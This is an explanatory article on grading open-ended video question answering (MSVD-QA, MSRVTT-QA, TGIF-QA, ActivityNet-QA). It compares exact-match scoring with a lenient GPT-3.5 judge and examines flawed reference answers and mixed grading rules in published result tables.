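# Lenient language-model grading of short-answer video question answering

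## What are the short-answer video datasets, and how does a language model grade them?

In open-ended video question answering, a machine learning model receives a video clip and a question about it, and has to answer in words without a list of options. One item in MSVD-QA, a dataset that researchers have used for this task since 2017, pairs a few seconds of video with the question "what is getting kicked into the goal?" The dataset stores a single reference answer, "ball", and a model's answer counts as right or wrong depending on how it compares with that reference.

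A person can usually make this comparison easily. "A soccer ball" is right, "a shoe" is wrong, and "an object" is debatable. But MSVD-QA has more than thirteen thousand test questions, and researchers want to score every model they build, so they need an automatic rule. For years they used exact match, which gives credit only for the string "ball". Since 2023, most papers on video-language models (language models with a video encoder attached) have used a second language model, the judge. It is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The judge accepts paraphrases, near-misses and sometimes plainly wrong answers, so what its scores show depends a good deal on the details of the grading.

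### The four datasets

Papers that use a judge tend to report results on the same four datasets, or on some of them.

| Dataset | Source of the videos | Clips | Questions | Test questions | Who or what wrote the answers | Typical reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | Microsoft's MSVD video description corpus | 1,970 | 50,505 | 13,157 | a program, from captions | one word |
| MSRVTT-QA | web videos in the MSR-VTT corpus | 10,000 | 243,680 | about 73,000 | a program, from captions | one word |
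| TGIF-QA FrameQA | animated GIFs from Tumblr | 71,741 (all tasks) | 165,165 (all tasks) | – | a program and people | one word |
| ActivityNet-QA | web videos in the ActivityNet corpus | 5,800 | 58,000 | about 8,000 | people | a word or a short phrase |

The totals come from a survey by Patel, Parikh and Shastri, *Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* (2021), and the rounded test splits come from *Look Before you Speak* (2020). TGIF-QA contains four tasks. Two are multiple choice, and one is counting how many times an action repeats. Papers that grade free answers use the fourth, FrameQA. *Temporal Pyramid Transformer with Multimodal Interaction for Video Question Answering* (2021) describes FrameQA questions as answerable from a single frame.

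Both the clips and the answers are short. *Modular Blended Attention Network for Video Question Answering* (2023) reports that clips average about ten seconds in MSVD-QA and last ten to thirty seconds in MSRVTT-QA. *Just Ask* (2020), which built a training set from narrated web videos, found that its answers were longer than those in MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA or ActivityNet-QA.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues built both MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA by running a question-generation tool over existing video descriptions and processing the output further, as they explain in *VideoQA*, the code repository for both datasets. This method can carry a caption's mistakes into the reference answers. It also produced a very uneven mix of questions. In the MSVD-QA test split, according to the counts in *Hierarchical Object-oriented Spatio-Temporal Reasoning for Video Question Answering* (2021), 8,149 questions begin with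 "what" and 4,552 with "who", which together make up almost 97 percent. Only 58 are "when" questions and 28 are "where" questions. Some of the "where" accuracies in the survey by Patel and colleagues (46.4, 50, 53.6 and 57.1 percent) are therefore just 13, 14, 15 and 16 right answers out of 28. Overall accuracy on MSVD-QA mostly measures whether a model can name the thing, action or kind of person that a caption mentioned.

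### Exact match

Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Video Question Answering*, another survey, give the standard definition of accuracy. Write $Q$ for the set of test questions, $a_q$ for the reference answer to question $q$, and $\hat{a}_q$ for the model's answer. Then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_q = a_q\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. "Ball" scores 1 against "ball". "Soccer ball" scores 0, and so does "shoe".

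This strictness suited the models that researchers graded this way. *Just Ask* notes that systems for visual question answering typically worked as classifiers over a fixed vocabulary of answers. The designers draw up one list of possible answers for the whole dataset. Given a clip and a question, the model assigns a probability to every entry on the list and answers with the most probable one. It cannot answer "a soccer ball" unless that phrase is on the list. Since it also trains on the dataset's reference answers, it learns which of several near-synonyms the dataset tends to use. Differences in wording still lower its score now and then (if both "man" and "person" are on the list, for example), but they have little effect on the score overall.

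Models that write their answers word by word fit the rule less well, and researchers had noticed this before the arrival of language-model judges. Zhong and colleagues describe two adaptations. The simpler one compares the answers position by position and awards credit for each word that agrees. That helps little with short references: "a ball" still scores zero against "ball", because the word in first position is "a". The other is WUPS, a measure that uses WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, to give each pair of words a similarity. For answers of a single word the calculation comes down to

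$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge \gamma \\ 0.1\,s & \text{if } s < \gamma \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two words in WordNet and $\gamma$ is a threshold that differs from dataset to dataset. WUPS is a lenient grader as well, but its leniency sits in a published number and a fixed database, so that anyone can work out in advance which near-misses will pass.

### The Video-ChatGPT protocol

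Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that replaced exact match in most later work in *Video-ChatGPT*. They joined an image encoder to Vicuna, an openly available chat model, and trained the combined model on 100,000 pairs of videos and instructions so that it could hold a conversation about a clip. They tested it zero-shot, meaning without training it on the test datasets. A chat model tested this way has not been trained to give the one-word answers that MSVD-QA uses, such as "ball". It may instead write "The man in the video is kicking a soccer ball into the goal", which is a fine answer but scores zero under exact match.

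The video model receives the clip and the question and gives a free-form answer. A script then inserts the question, the reference answer (labeled "Correct Answer") and the video model's answer (labeled "Predicted Answer") into a prompt for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that serves as judge. The judge receives no frames from the video and no description of it. For each question, it returns a "yes" or "no" and a score. The script extracts both, and the researchers average them over the test set.

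If $J_q$ is the judge's verdict on question $q$ and $s_q$ its score, the two reported numbers are

$$\text{judged accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[J_q = \text{yes}\right], \qquad \text{mean judge score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_q$$

The first is calculated like exact-match accuracy, except that the judge's verdict replaces the string comparison. Papers report both as "accuracy".

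Sources disagree slightly about the scale. Maaz and colleagues describe a score from 1 to 5, while *Valley* (2023), which presents another video assistant, prints a full prompt that uses 0 to 5. The published results fit the 0-to-5 scale better. In the Video-ChatGPT comparison, an earlier model, Video-LLaMA, has a judged accuracy of 12.4 percent on ActivityNet-QA and a mean score of 1.1. If the lowest score were 1 and answers marked "yes" earned at least 4, the mean would be at least about 1.4, so the judge must have given some zeros.

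Video-ChatGPT reached 64.9 percent accuracy on MSVD-QA with a mean score of 3.3, 49.3 percent on MSRVTT-QA (2.8), 51.4 percent on TGIF-QA (3.0) and 35.2 percent on ActivityNet-QA (2.8). Accuracy and mean score usually rise and fall together, but in the same comparison on MSVD-QA, Video Chat had higher accuracy than LLaMA Adapter (56.3 to 54.9 percent) and a lower mean score (2.8 to 3.1). The score therefore adds some information to the verdict, but the prompt doesn't define what a 2 or a 3 means.

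Maaz and colleagues checked their grading with a different judge, the open model Vicuna-1.5, and found a similar ranking of models. But they ran this check on their other benchmark, in which GPT-3.5 rates longer descriptions on five qualities such as consistency and attention to detail. The result applies to yes-or-no grading against one-word references only by analogy.

### Where the prompt invites leniency

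The prompt in *Valley* is only a few lines long. It describes the judge as a chatbot that evaluates answers, and its task as comparing the predicted answer with the correct one to "determine if they match meaningfully". The judge should focus on the meaningful match, "consider synonyms or paraphrases as valid matches", and evaluate whether the prediction is correct compared to the answer. It should return a "yes" or "no" and a whole-number score as a small piece of Python code, with no explanation.

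The line about synonyms is the obvious source of leniency, but it is also the reason for using a judge, since without it "soccer ball" would be marked wrong, as it was under exact match. No line in the prompt covers an answer that is broader than the reference ("sports equipment" for "ball"), hedges between two possibilities, or contains the right word among several false claims. "Match meaningfully" is loose enough to allow all three, so a judge can answer "yes" to "a ball or maybe a shoe" without breaking any instruction.

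The prompt's only sample reply is a "yes" with a score of 4.8, even though the prompt requires a whole number. This single positive example could plausibly also tilt a model like GPT-3.5 towards "yes" in doubtful cases, but that is a conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment with the sample reversed. Because the prompt bans explanations, there is no record of why a doubtful answer passed.

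*Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) later adapted the original prompt to grade answers about human movement. It keeps nearly the same wording, with a single score between 0 and 1, but adds worked examples. "Jog" for "run" earns full marks, "right arm" for "right hand" and "sit/walk" for "sit" each earn half, and "left arm" for "right hand" earns nothing. Some of these choices are debatable, since the difference between a jog and a run might matter in a study of fine-grained motion. But the original prompt gives no such examples, so GPT-3.5 has to make every choice of this kind by itself, question by question.

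The judge can still reject a correct answer, because it cannot see the clip and has only the reference to compare against. Suppose the video shows a dog chasing a cat, but the caption mentioned only the cat, so the reference answer to "Which animal is running?" is "cat". If the model answers "dog", a judge that follows the prompt should output "no". The prompt's wording lets the judge readily accept different phrasing, but the judge cannot correct for a reference that is wrong or incomplete.

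### Use of the protocol in 2026

Researchers still use this protocol, although GPT-3.5 is an old model and many video benchmarks have appeared since 2023. Pan, Dou and Li followed Video-ChatGPT's question-answering evaluation in *Frequency-Modulated Visual Restoration for Matryoshka Large Multimodal Models* (March 2026), a paper on reducing the amount of visual data that a model must process. Their best configuration reaches 79.1 percent on MSVD-QA, 65.2 on MSRVTT-QA and 53.4 on ActivityNet-QA. They compare these results with those of older systems, and the accuracies they list for Video-ChatGPT and Video Chat match the ones published in 2023 to the last digit. Presumably they copied them, which is common practice. Comparing new results with copied ones assumes that the judge has graded in the same way throughout, but OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-3.5.

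In *Don't Ask the LLM* (October 2026), Shin, Lim and colleagues applied the protocol to a similar problem. They discarded most of the visual tokens, the units in which a model receives an image, and measured how much accuracy remained. They kept the original correctness prompt and procedure for extracting scores from the replies, with GPT-3.5-turbo as judge. With all 2,048 tokens, the Video-LLaVA model scores 47.1 on the FrameQA task of TGIF-QA, 69.8 on MSVD-QA and 56.7 on MSRVTT-QA. With 136 tokens, it scores 44.9, 66.3 and 54.4. The paper's main claim about video is that the method keeps 95.4 percent of performance, a figure calculated by averaging the ratios between these judged accuracies.

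Video-LLaVA's score on TGIF-QA is nearly 23 points lower in the 2026 paper than in *SlowFast-LLaVA* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which lists it at 70.0. The two papers' figures for Video-LLaVA on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA differ by less than three points. The tables alone don't show the cause, but a different release of the judge or a different set of questions could contribute. Xu and colleagues say that they report results on the validation set for every dataset except ActivityNet-QA, whereas many other papers use the test split. Saying that an evaluation follows the Video-ChatGPT protocol evidently leaves details like these unspecified.

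### Preference training and hallucination

In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question, and the model being trained is adjusted to make answers like the better one more likely. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on these pairs directly, without a separate model to assign rewards.

In this setting, a hallucination is a video model's statement about something the video does not show. For example, a model hallucinates if it describes a cheering crowd behind a goal when the video shows no crowd there, even if it describes the ball correctly.

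Developers often hope that preference training will reduce hallucination, and judged accuracy on the four datasets is a convenient number to cite. A model that hallucinates an object will sometimes name it in its answer, the answer will then disagree with the reference, and the judge will output "no". Fewer hallucinations should therefore mean more "yes" verdicts. Scores do rise after preference training in at least one prominent case. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-Video has a judged accuracy of 53.5 percent on ActivityNet-QA, and the version trained with DPO on an AI system's preferences has 60.2 percent. The mean judge score rises from 3.2 to 3.5.

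A gain of almost seven points is large for a change in training that does not alter the architecture, but the scores come from a judge that has never seen the video. If the reference answer is "ball" and the model mentions both the ball and the imaginary crowd, the judge cannot tell that the stand was empty, and the prompt does not tell it to penalize invented details.

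## How far apart are exact-match and judged accuracy, and why?

FrozenBiLM, which Yang, Miech and colleagues presented in *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering via Frozen Bidirectional Language Models* (2022), scores 33.8 percent on MSVD-QA without any training on the dataset. Video-ChatGPT, which appeared a year later and was also not trained on the dataset, scores 64.9 percent. The first score comes from exact match and the second from a GPT-3.5 judge, so the difference doesn't show that video models became about twice as good in a year. On this dataset, the scoring rule may matter as much as the model.

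### What exact match marks wrong

In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) counted exact match's mistakes on still images. They collected about 22,100 answers that image models had given on three datasets and asked five people, who saw the image but not the reference answers, to judge each one. In 3,601 cases (16.3 percent), at least four of the five accepted an answer that string matching had scored below 0.5. In 379 cases (1.7 percent), string matching gave credit to an answer that at most one person accepted.

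They also sorted 400 wrongly rejected answers by hand, 100 from each of four model-dataset pairs. An answer could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Why the strings differed | Share of the 400 | Pair of answers from the image study | Video case (answer / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers are valid | 34.25% | "balance" / "pushing" (what the sticks are for) | "towel" / another object that the person holds up |
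| Too much or too little detail, or extra words | 27.75% | "on the right" / "right" | "a soccer ball" / "ball" |
| Synonym or near-synonym | 21.0% | "field" / "plains" | "bike" / "bicycle" |
| Vague question or evasive answer | 18.0% | "many" / a number of sheep | "outside" / "park" |
| Same stem, different form | 5.75% | "rectangular" / "rectangle" | "knitting a sweater" / "knit sweater" |
| Broader or narrower category | 5.0% | "vegetables" / "carrots" | "interviewer" / "person" |

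The remaining categories are small. In 8.25 percent of cases, Mañas and colleagues thought the human raters were wrong and the string comparison was right. In 3.75 percent, the model had answered "unknown", and in 2 percent, the question could have referred to several objects.

Some of the video cases are real, and the rest are invented. *TOGA* (Gupta, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives "towel" and "interviewer" as answers from its own video model that differ from the MSVD-QA reference but may still be relevant. The paper describes an interviewer as a special type of person, so the reference for that question was presumably "person". In ActivityNet-QA, "knit sweater" is the reference answer to a question about what a sitting man is doing. FrozenBiLM reproduced that odd phrase because it picks its answers from a list. A chat model would more likely write "knitting a sweater", which exact match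 would mark wrong.

A judge that reads only text can correct most mismatches caused by synonyms, extra words and inflected forms, because these are differences in language. It helps less with the largest group of mismatches, where only the clip shows whether a second answer is also right. Mañas and colleagues' judge helped most with wordy answers and synonyms.

String matching is probably harsher on MSVD-QA than on most of the three image datasets, because MSVD-QA stores only one reference answer per question. VQAv2, one of the image datasets, stores ten, which gives a model ten chances to match an accepted wording. Mañas and colleagues measured the rank correlation between string matching and human ratings, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order. For BLIP-2, the correlation is 0.72 on VQAv2 and 0.41 on VG-QA, which has a single reference per question.

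### The levels reported on MSVD-QA

Models trained on MSVD-QA up to 2020 scored roughly 32 to 37 percent by exact match. Fine-tuned models then improved quickly, and FrozenBiLM, which Yang and colleagues trained on the dataset, reached 54.8 percent in 2022. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (Choudhury, Niinuma and colleagues, 2023) still lists that figure as the best supervised result in its comparison. The paper's own system, ProViQ, is not trained on the dataset. It uses a language model to write a short Python program that calls vision tools, such as an object detector, and runs the program on the clip.

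Reported accuracy is much higher for the chat models of 2023 and 2024. *FreeVA* (Wu, 2024) collected many of these results while testing whether image chat models can answer questions about video without video training.

| System | Trained on MSVD-QA | Grading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN (2020) | yes | exact match | 36.8% |
| Just Ask | yes | exact match | 47.5% |
| All-in-one (2022) | yes | exact match | 48.3% |
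| FrozenBiLM, fine-tuned (2022) | yes | exact match | 54.8% |
| FrozenBiLM, zero-shot (2022) | no | exact match | 33.8% |
| ProViQ (2023) | no | exact match after mapping to a word list | 37.5% |
| Video-ChatGPT (2023) | no | judge | 64.9% |
| Video-LLaVA (2023) | no | judge | 70.7% |
| FreeVA with Dense Connector, 34B (2024) | no | judge | 77.4% |

The earliest chat models scored between 51 and 57 percent, and most later ones between 65 and 80. Wu also obtained 82.4 percent with an older release of the judge, so the judged scores are not all directly comparable. Still, every judged score in the table from Video-ChatGPT onward is higher than the best fine-tuned exact-match score, although the chat models were not trained on the dataset's questions.

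### Four parts of the gap

Write $E$ for a model's exact-match accuracy, $J$ for its judged accuracy, and $T$ for the share of its answers that a careful person who had watched the clips would call right. If $A$ is an older model with an exact-match score and $B$ a newer one with a judged score, then

$$J_B - E_A = (T_B - T_A) + (T_A - E_A) + (J_B - T_B)$$

The first bracket is the real difference between the models. The second is the credit the older model lost under exact match. Some answers fail because the model has not learned the dataset's format, and others because it chose a legitimate synonym or a different level of detail. Flawed references also shift this term. The last bracket is the judge's net error, which is false acceptances minus false rejections. For FrozenBiLM and Video-ChatGPT, the left side is 31.1 points. Neither paper measures $T$, so the split has to be estimated from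 indirect evidence.

Prompt format can greatly affect accuracy. FrozenBiLM fills in a blank in a line of text, choosing from about 1,000 answers, and a period and an end marker follow the blank. When Yang and colleagues removed this ending from the prompt of the version without speech, accuracy on the same MSVD-QA videos and questions fell from 33.7 to 2.8 percent. According to them, the ending forces the model to give a concise answer.

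Their few-shot results support the same conclusion. Training on 1 percent of the MSVD-QA training data (fewer than 400 questions) raises FrozenBiLM's score from 33.8 to 46.5 percent, and the other 99 percent adds only 8.3 points. On MSRVTT-QA, 1 percent of the data more than doubles the score, from 16.7 to 36.0 percent. Some of the gain may come from better recognition of what is in the clips, but a few hundred questions seem better suited to teaching a model which words the dataset tends to use in its answers.

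Without fine-tuning, Just Ask answers 1.7 percent of the "who" questions in MSVD-QA correctly, according to the breakdown by Choudhury and colleagues. After fine-tuning, it answers 47.5 percent of all questions correctly. The model probably could recognize a man or a woman before fine-tuning but used words that exact match didn't accept.

The image study gives a rough estimate of the loss from legitimate differences in wording. Exact match wrongly rejected 16.3 percent of answers, but the human raters seem to have erred on 8.25 percent of those, which leaves about 15 percent of all answers. If the same share applied to FrozenBiLM on MSVD-QA, it would cover about half of the 31 points, though it would also include some of the format losses. That assumption is very uncertain because the models and the number of references differ.

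It is hard to tell from exact match how much of the gap is due to better models. ProViQ uses much newer components than FrozenBiLM, yet it gains only 3.7 points on MSVD-QA, compared with 24.2 on TGIF-QA and 16.4 on ActivityNet-QA. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the datasets' labels. If they are right, exact match on MSVD-QA would miss much of any real progress.

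Comparing all four datasets is more informative. For each one, Maaz and colleagues list an exact-match score for FrozenBiLM and a judged score for Video-ChatGPT.

| Dataset | FrozenBiLM, exact match | Video-ChatGPT, judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 32.2 | 64.9 | 32.7 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 16.8 | 49.3 | 32.5 |
| TGIF-QA FrameQA | 41.0 | 51.4 | 10.4 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 24.7 | 35.2 | 10.5 |

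The gap is three times as large on the two datasets where a program turned captions into "what" and "who" questions as it is on TGIF-QA and ActivityNet-QA. If it came only from a better model, one would expect it to be more even. TGIF-QA's FrameQA questions ask about colors, numbers, objects and locations, and many ActivityNet-QA questions have a yes-or-no answer. Answers like "yes", "red" and "two" have few synonyms, so a lenient judge can accept little that exact match would reject. Some judged scores on these two datasets are lower than FrozenBiLM's exact-match score, such as Video Chat's 34.4 percent on TGIF-QA and Video-LLaMA's 12.4 percent on ActivityNet-QA.

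So wording and grading probably explain a good deal of the extra 22 points on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA. Video-ChatGPT could also be better at the kinds of question in these two datasets. The comparison can't separate deserved credit for correct answers from false acceptance of wrong ones, since both are more likely when answers can vary.

The clearest way to compare exact match with a judge is to grade the same predictions by both methods and by people. Mañas and colleagues did this for questions about images. On OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions often need outside knowledge, the models ranked in the same order under exact match and the judge, but BLIP-2 and PromptCap, which both write free-form answers, scored closer together under the judge. Changing the grading rule can therefore preserve a ranking but alter the size of an improvement, which is what papers usually report.

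Yang and colleagues released FrozenBiLM's code and trained models, so as a first step anyone could easily pass its MSVD-QA answers to the judge and obtain $J_A$. Both models' scores, $J_A$ and $J_B$, would then at least follow the same grading rule, but human ratings would be needed to find out how many of the judge's "yes" verdicts were correct for each model.

### FrozenBiLM's score in tables of judged results

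Most readers see the old exact-match numbers in tables that list them with judged scores as one series. The first such table was the Video-ChatGPT comparison, which lists FrozenBiLM's 32.2 percent on MSVD-QA above the judged scores of the chat models, with a dash in place of its mean judge score. Maaz and colleagues describe the evaluation as GPT-assisted and don't mention that FrozenBiLM's accuracy was measured by exact match.

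The FrozenBiLM paper reports top-1 accuracy, meaning that the most probable answer on the list has to be the reference answer. The 32.2 comes from the paper's ablations, experiments that remove parts of the system to see what each contributes. It is the score of a version without adapters, the small trainable modules inside the language model, whereas the full system scores 33.8. All four of FrozenBiLM's numbers in the Video-ChatGPT table match this reduced version. The table's caption also describes every model in the comparison as a 7-billion-parameter variant, but FrozenBiLM's language model has 890 million parameters.

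Using the reduced version lowers FrozenBiLM's score on MSVD-QA by only 1.6 points. Mixing grading rules matters far more, and later papers have repeated it. *MovieChat+* (Song, Chai and colleagues, 2024) includes FrozenBiLM in a table captioned as a GPT-3.5 evaluation. Gupta and colleagues (2025) list 32.2 again, at the top of a column that ends with their own 73.8, and define accuracy in that column as the percentage of "yes" responses from a language model.

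Wu's table also has a column for the judge version. For FrozenBiLM it lists the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5-turbo, with an asterisk to mark a guess based on the paper's date. The guess can't be right, because Yang and colleagues published their results in June 2022, nine months before that release. Wu copied the score from Maaz and colleagues, along with the model size of 7 billion parameters. By 2024, then, even a paper urging researchers to state which judge they used mistook this score for a judged one.

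### Rules between exact match and a judge

Several rules give partial credit, or accept longer answers, without asking a language model for a verdict. WUPS, the WordNet measure with a threshold, is the one closest to the history of these datasets. Its similarity for two words $a$ and $b$ depends on how deep they sit in WordNet's tree of categories:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

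where $c$ is the most specific category that contains both. "Dog" and "cat" each sit at level 14, counting the root as 1, and their shared category "carnivore" sits at level 12, so $s = 24/28 \approx 0.86$. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that mistakes a cat for a dog earns 0.086 of a point. With a threshold of 0.8 it earns 0.86, nearly full marks for a plain error. The measure captures how related two categories are, and related categories are exactly the ones that a video model is likely to confuse. It takes no account of the question either, so the same pair of words gets the same credit whether the question asks for the species or for anything that moves.

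METEOR, a measure from machine translation, matches individual words by their surface form, stem or meaning, and combines precision (the share of words in the answer that match) with recall (the share of words in the reference that match). It can thus credit "balls" for "ball". Its original formula is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right)$$

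where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a chunk is a run of matching words in the same order. The second factor rewards long runs, which makes sense for a translated sentence. With a one-word reference there is at most one match and one chunk, so even "ball" against "ball" gets only 0.5. "The man in the video is kicking a soccer ball into the goal" gets 0.23, because 12 of its 13 words match nothing. A fluent answer still loses more than half of what the bare word earns.

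In the image study, METEOR's overall correlation with human ratings is 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 of exact match. METEOR does better than exact match when there is only one reference answer, as in MSVD-QA (0.49 against 0.41 for BLIP-2 on VG-QA). Mañas and colleagues also tried a softer string comparison based on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. Its overall correlation is 0.64, but it fails when a small change in spelling greatly changes the meaning, as with digits in answers to counting questions. BERTScore, which compares the words' numerical representations in a language model, has a correlation of only 0.31. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to its design, which suits full sentences better than short answers.

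Another option is containment, which counts an answer as correct if the reference word appears anywhere in it. This accepts "a soccer ball" for "ball" without a language model. But it still rejects "bike" for "bicycle", and it accepts "a ball or a shoe", "not a ball", and any list of objects long enough to include the right one. An implementation that matches letters instead of whole words would also accept "woman" when the reference is "man", a serious bug on a dataset where more than a third of the test questions begin with "who".

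Choudhury and colleagues use a different kind of rule for ProViQ. They convert its free answer into the nearest entry on a list of common training answers, using numerical representations of words, and then apply exact match. For each question type, they limit the list to answers that occur with that type in the training set. On MSVD-QA, accuracy stays between 36.7 and 37.7 percent whichever list or word representation they use. On MSRVTT-QA, changing only the word representation raises accuracy from 14.4 to 22.1 percent. On iVQA, a dataset of instructional videos, they found that the conversion often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

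### The case for a judge and ProViQ's reply

The obvious argument against exact match is that it penalizes models for writing freely. Mañas and colleagues add that a flaw in the metric should not influence how people build models, as it did when some researchers reshaped their models' answers to resemble the references. This is a good argument, and it applies fully to Video-ChatGPT, whose users want sentences.

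In the same study, a GPT-3.5 judge had an overall correlation with human ratings of 0.69, against 0.60 for exact match. For BLIP-2 on the single-reference dataset, the figures were 0.60 and 0.41. However, this judge had a more helpful prompt than the one in the Video-ChatGPT protocol. It included eight worked examples, required a reason before the rating, and allowed a middle grade for incomplete answers. With the open model Flan-T5 as judge, cutting the examples from eight to one lowered the correlation on the development data from 0.67 to 0.59. The advantage over exact match may therefore not carry over to the Video-ChatGPT prompt, which has one sample reply and no explanations.

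The judge's advantage also depends on how often the graded model is wrong. For the older BLIP model on VQAv2 and OK-VQA, exact match agrees with people slightly better than the GPT-3.5 judge does. BLIP's answers received an average human score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. According to the study, exact match is good at catching wrong answers, while a judge accepts some of them. On MSVD-QA, having a single reference favors the judge, but a weak video model favors exact match because it produces many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

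Choudhury and colleagues decided against using a GPT-3.5 judge to evaluate ProViQ. They concede that top-1 accuracy requires a single correct answer even though many questions are ill-posed and have several. They also consider the judge suitable for measuring conversational ability, but call it "unreliable" for measuring accuracy and say it "often leads to incorrect evaluation". They don't report how many verdicts they checked or what share was wrong, so this is an informed impression rather than a measured error rate.

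Because ProViQ was scored by exact match, its 37.5 percent can be compared directly with FrozenBiLM's 33.8. The paper left chat models with judged scores out of its comparison. As a result, the published figures don't show whether ProViQ or Video-ChatGPT, two systems from the same year, answers more MSVD-QA questions correctly.

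## How often are the reference answers ambiguous or wrong?

Choudhury and colleagues attribute ProViQ's small gain on MSVD-QA to the dataset's labels. They write that MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA have a "large fraction of ambiguously or incorrectly labeled questions", but they give no count. The only published count for either dataset seems to be from a check of 50 MSRVTT-QA items, in which about one reference answer in eight was wrong or too ambiguous to grade. Many of these flaws come from the way a program generated the questions.

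### From a caption to a question

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had already captioned the clips in both datasets for research on video description. Cascianelli, Costante and colleagues (2021) report an average of 43 captions per clip in MSVD and 20 in MSR-VTT in *The Role of the Input in Natural Language Video Description*. The MSVD workers had to describe the main actor and action in one complete sentence.

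*Just Ask* identifies the program that Xu and colleagues ran over these captions as a question generator that Michael Heilman and Noah Smith published in 2010. It uses hand-written grammar rules to turn a sentence into candidate questions and a statistical model to rank them, without using the video.

*Self-Adaptive Sampling for Efficient Video Question-Answering on Image–Text Models* (2023) quotes two questions about one MSVD-QA clip. One is "what does a small dog wildly play with?", and the other is "what wildly plays with a ball?" Both probably come from a caption like "a small dog wildly plays with a ball", in roughly these steps:

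1. The program parses the sentence and finds phrases that could serve as answers, here "a small dog" and "a ball".
2. To ask about the dog, it replaces "a small dog" with "what" and leaves the other words alone. For a person, it would use "who".
3. To ask about the ball, it removes "a ball", puts "what does" at the front and changes "plays" to "play".
4. Further processing cuts each answer down to one word, presumably "dog" and "ball".

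The last step apparently removes verb endings. For example, the reference answer to the MSRVTT-QA question "what is a clip doing?" is "show". Under exact match, a model that answered "showing" would get no credit.

The rest of the caption, including any mistakes, goes into the question. The program has no information about anything the caption writer left out. Su, Chang and colleagues (2021) object to the method in *End-to-End Video Question-Answer Generation with Generator-Pretester Network* because even a good caption omits details such as people's clothes and facial expressions.

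### The same question with different answers

Each clip has dozens of captions, so the program can easily generate the same question twice with different answers. Cascianelli and colleagues show several captions of an MSVD clip in which a man cries on another man's shoulder. One worker wrote "A man crys" and another wrote "The person is dancing". If they had written "a man is crying" and "a man is dancing", the program could have turned both into "what is a man doing?", with the answer "cry" for one and "dance" for the other.

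One of the captions in that example is wrong, but two correct captions can also conflict. "A man is slicing an onion" and "a man is slicing a vegetable" both produce the question "what is a man slicing?", with the answers "onion" and "vegetable". A model that always gives the same answer to the same clip and question can match only one of them. If a question occurs $n$ times for a clip and its most common reference answer occurs $m$ times, such a model can get at most $m$ of the $n$ items right under exact match.

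Anyone with the test files could count these conflicts, but nobody seems to have published a count. Both datasets have about 25 questions per clip, enough for many repeats. But MSVD-QA has only 50,505 questions from about 80,000 captions, which means many captions have no question in the final dataset. Some of the questions discarded during processing may have been repeats.

Differences in wording and detail probably cause more conflicts between answers than mistakes do. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) examined about 225,000 judgments by crowd workers of why people had answered the same question about an image differently. The most common reasons were ambiguous questions, synonyms and different levels of detail, and spam was among the rarest. Correcting errors in the MSVD captions also removed little of the disagreement between them. Cascianelli and colleagues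 scored one human caption per clip against the clip's other captions, as if a model had written it. The average METEOR score was 43.6 out of 100 before they corrected the errors and 47.5 after.

### Questions that people wrote

To build *ActivityNet-QA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write ten questions for each video. The videos average three minutes. Each set of questions includes one about motion, one about where things are and one about the order of events. Different workers wrote the answers and sent back any question they thought was unanswerable for another check. Several workers answered a random portion of the questions, and the majority answer became the reference.

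Yu and colleagues also kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers nearly equal. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2016) say in *Leveraging Video Descriptions to Learn Video Question Answering* that the generator behind MSVD-QA can produce yes-or-no questions only when the answer is "yes". They used the same generator to build another dataset, Video-QA, and had to borrow questions from unrelated videos to get any "no" answers.

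ActivityNet-QA has flaws of its own, some of them from translation. The workers wrote in Chinese, and Yu and colleagues ran each sentence through four translation engines. They checked a sentence by hand if the four versions differed too much, and otherwise kept Baidu's version. One example in their paper is "What are the person wearing earphones doing?" The odd reference "knit sweater", which FrozenBiLM reproduced, may well also come from translation. Each question also has only one stored answer, so using human writers does not solve the problem of synonyms.

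### The audit of 50 MSRVTT-QA items

Lin, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fast Adaptation of Pretrained Contrastive Models for Multi-channel Video-Language Retrieval*, drew 50 random items from MSRVTT-QA and compared each question and answer with the video. The intervals below are 95 percent Wilson intervals, calculated here from their percentages as

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

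where $\hat{p}$ is the share in the sample, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$.

| Flaw | Items out of 50 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question has grammatical errors | 12 | 24% | 14–37% |
| Question is ambiguous | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Question does not quite fit the video | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |
| Answer does not fit the video, or is too ambiguous to judge | 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
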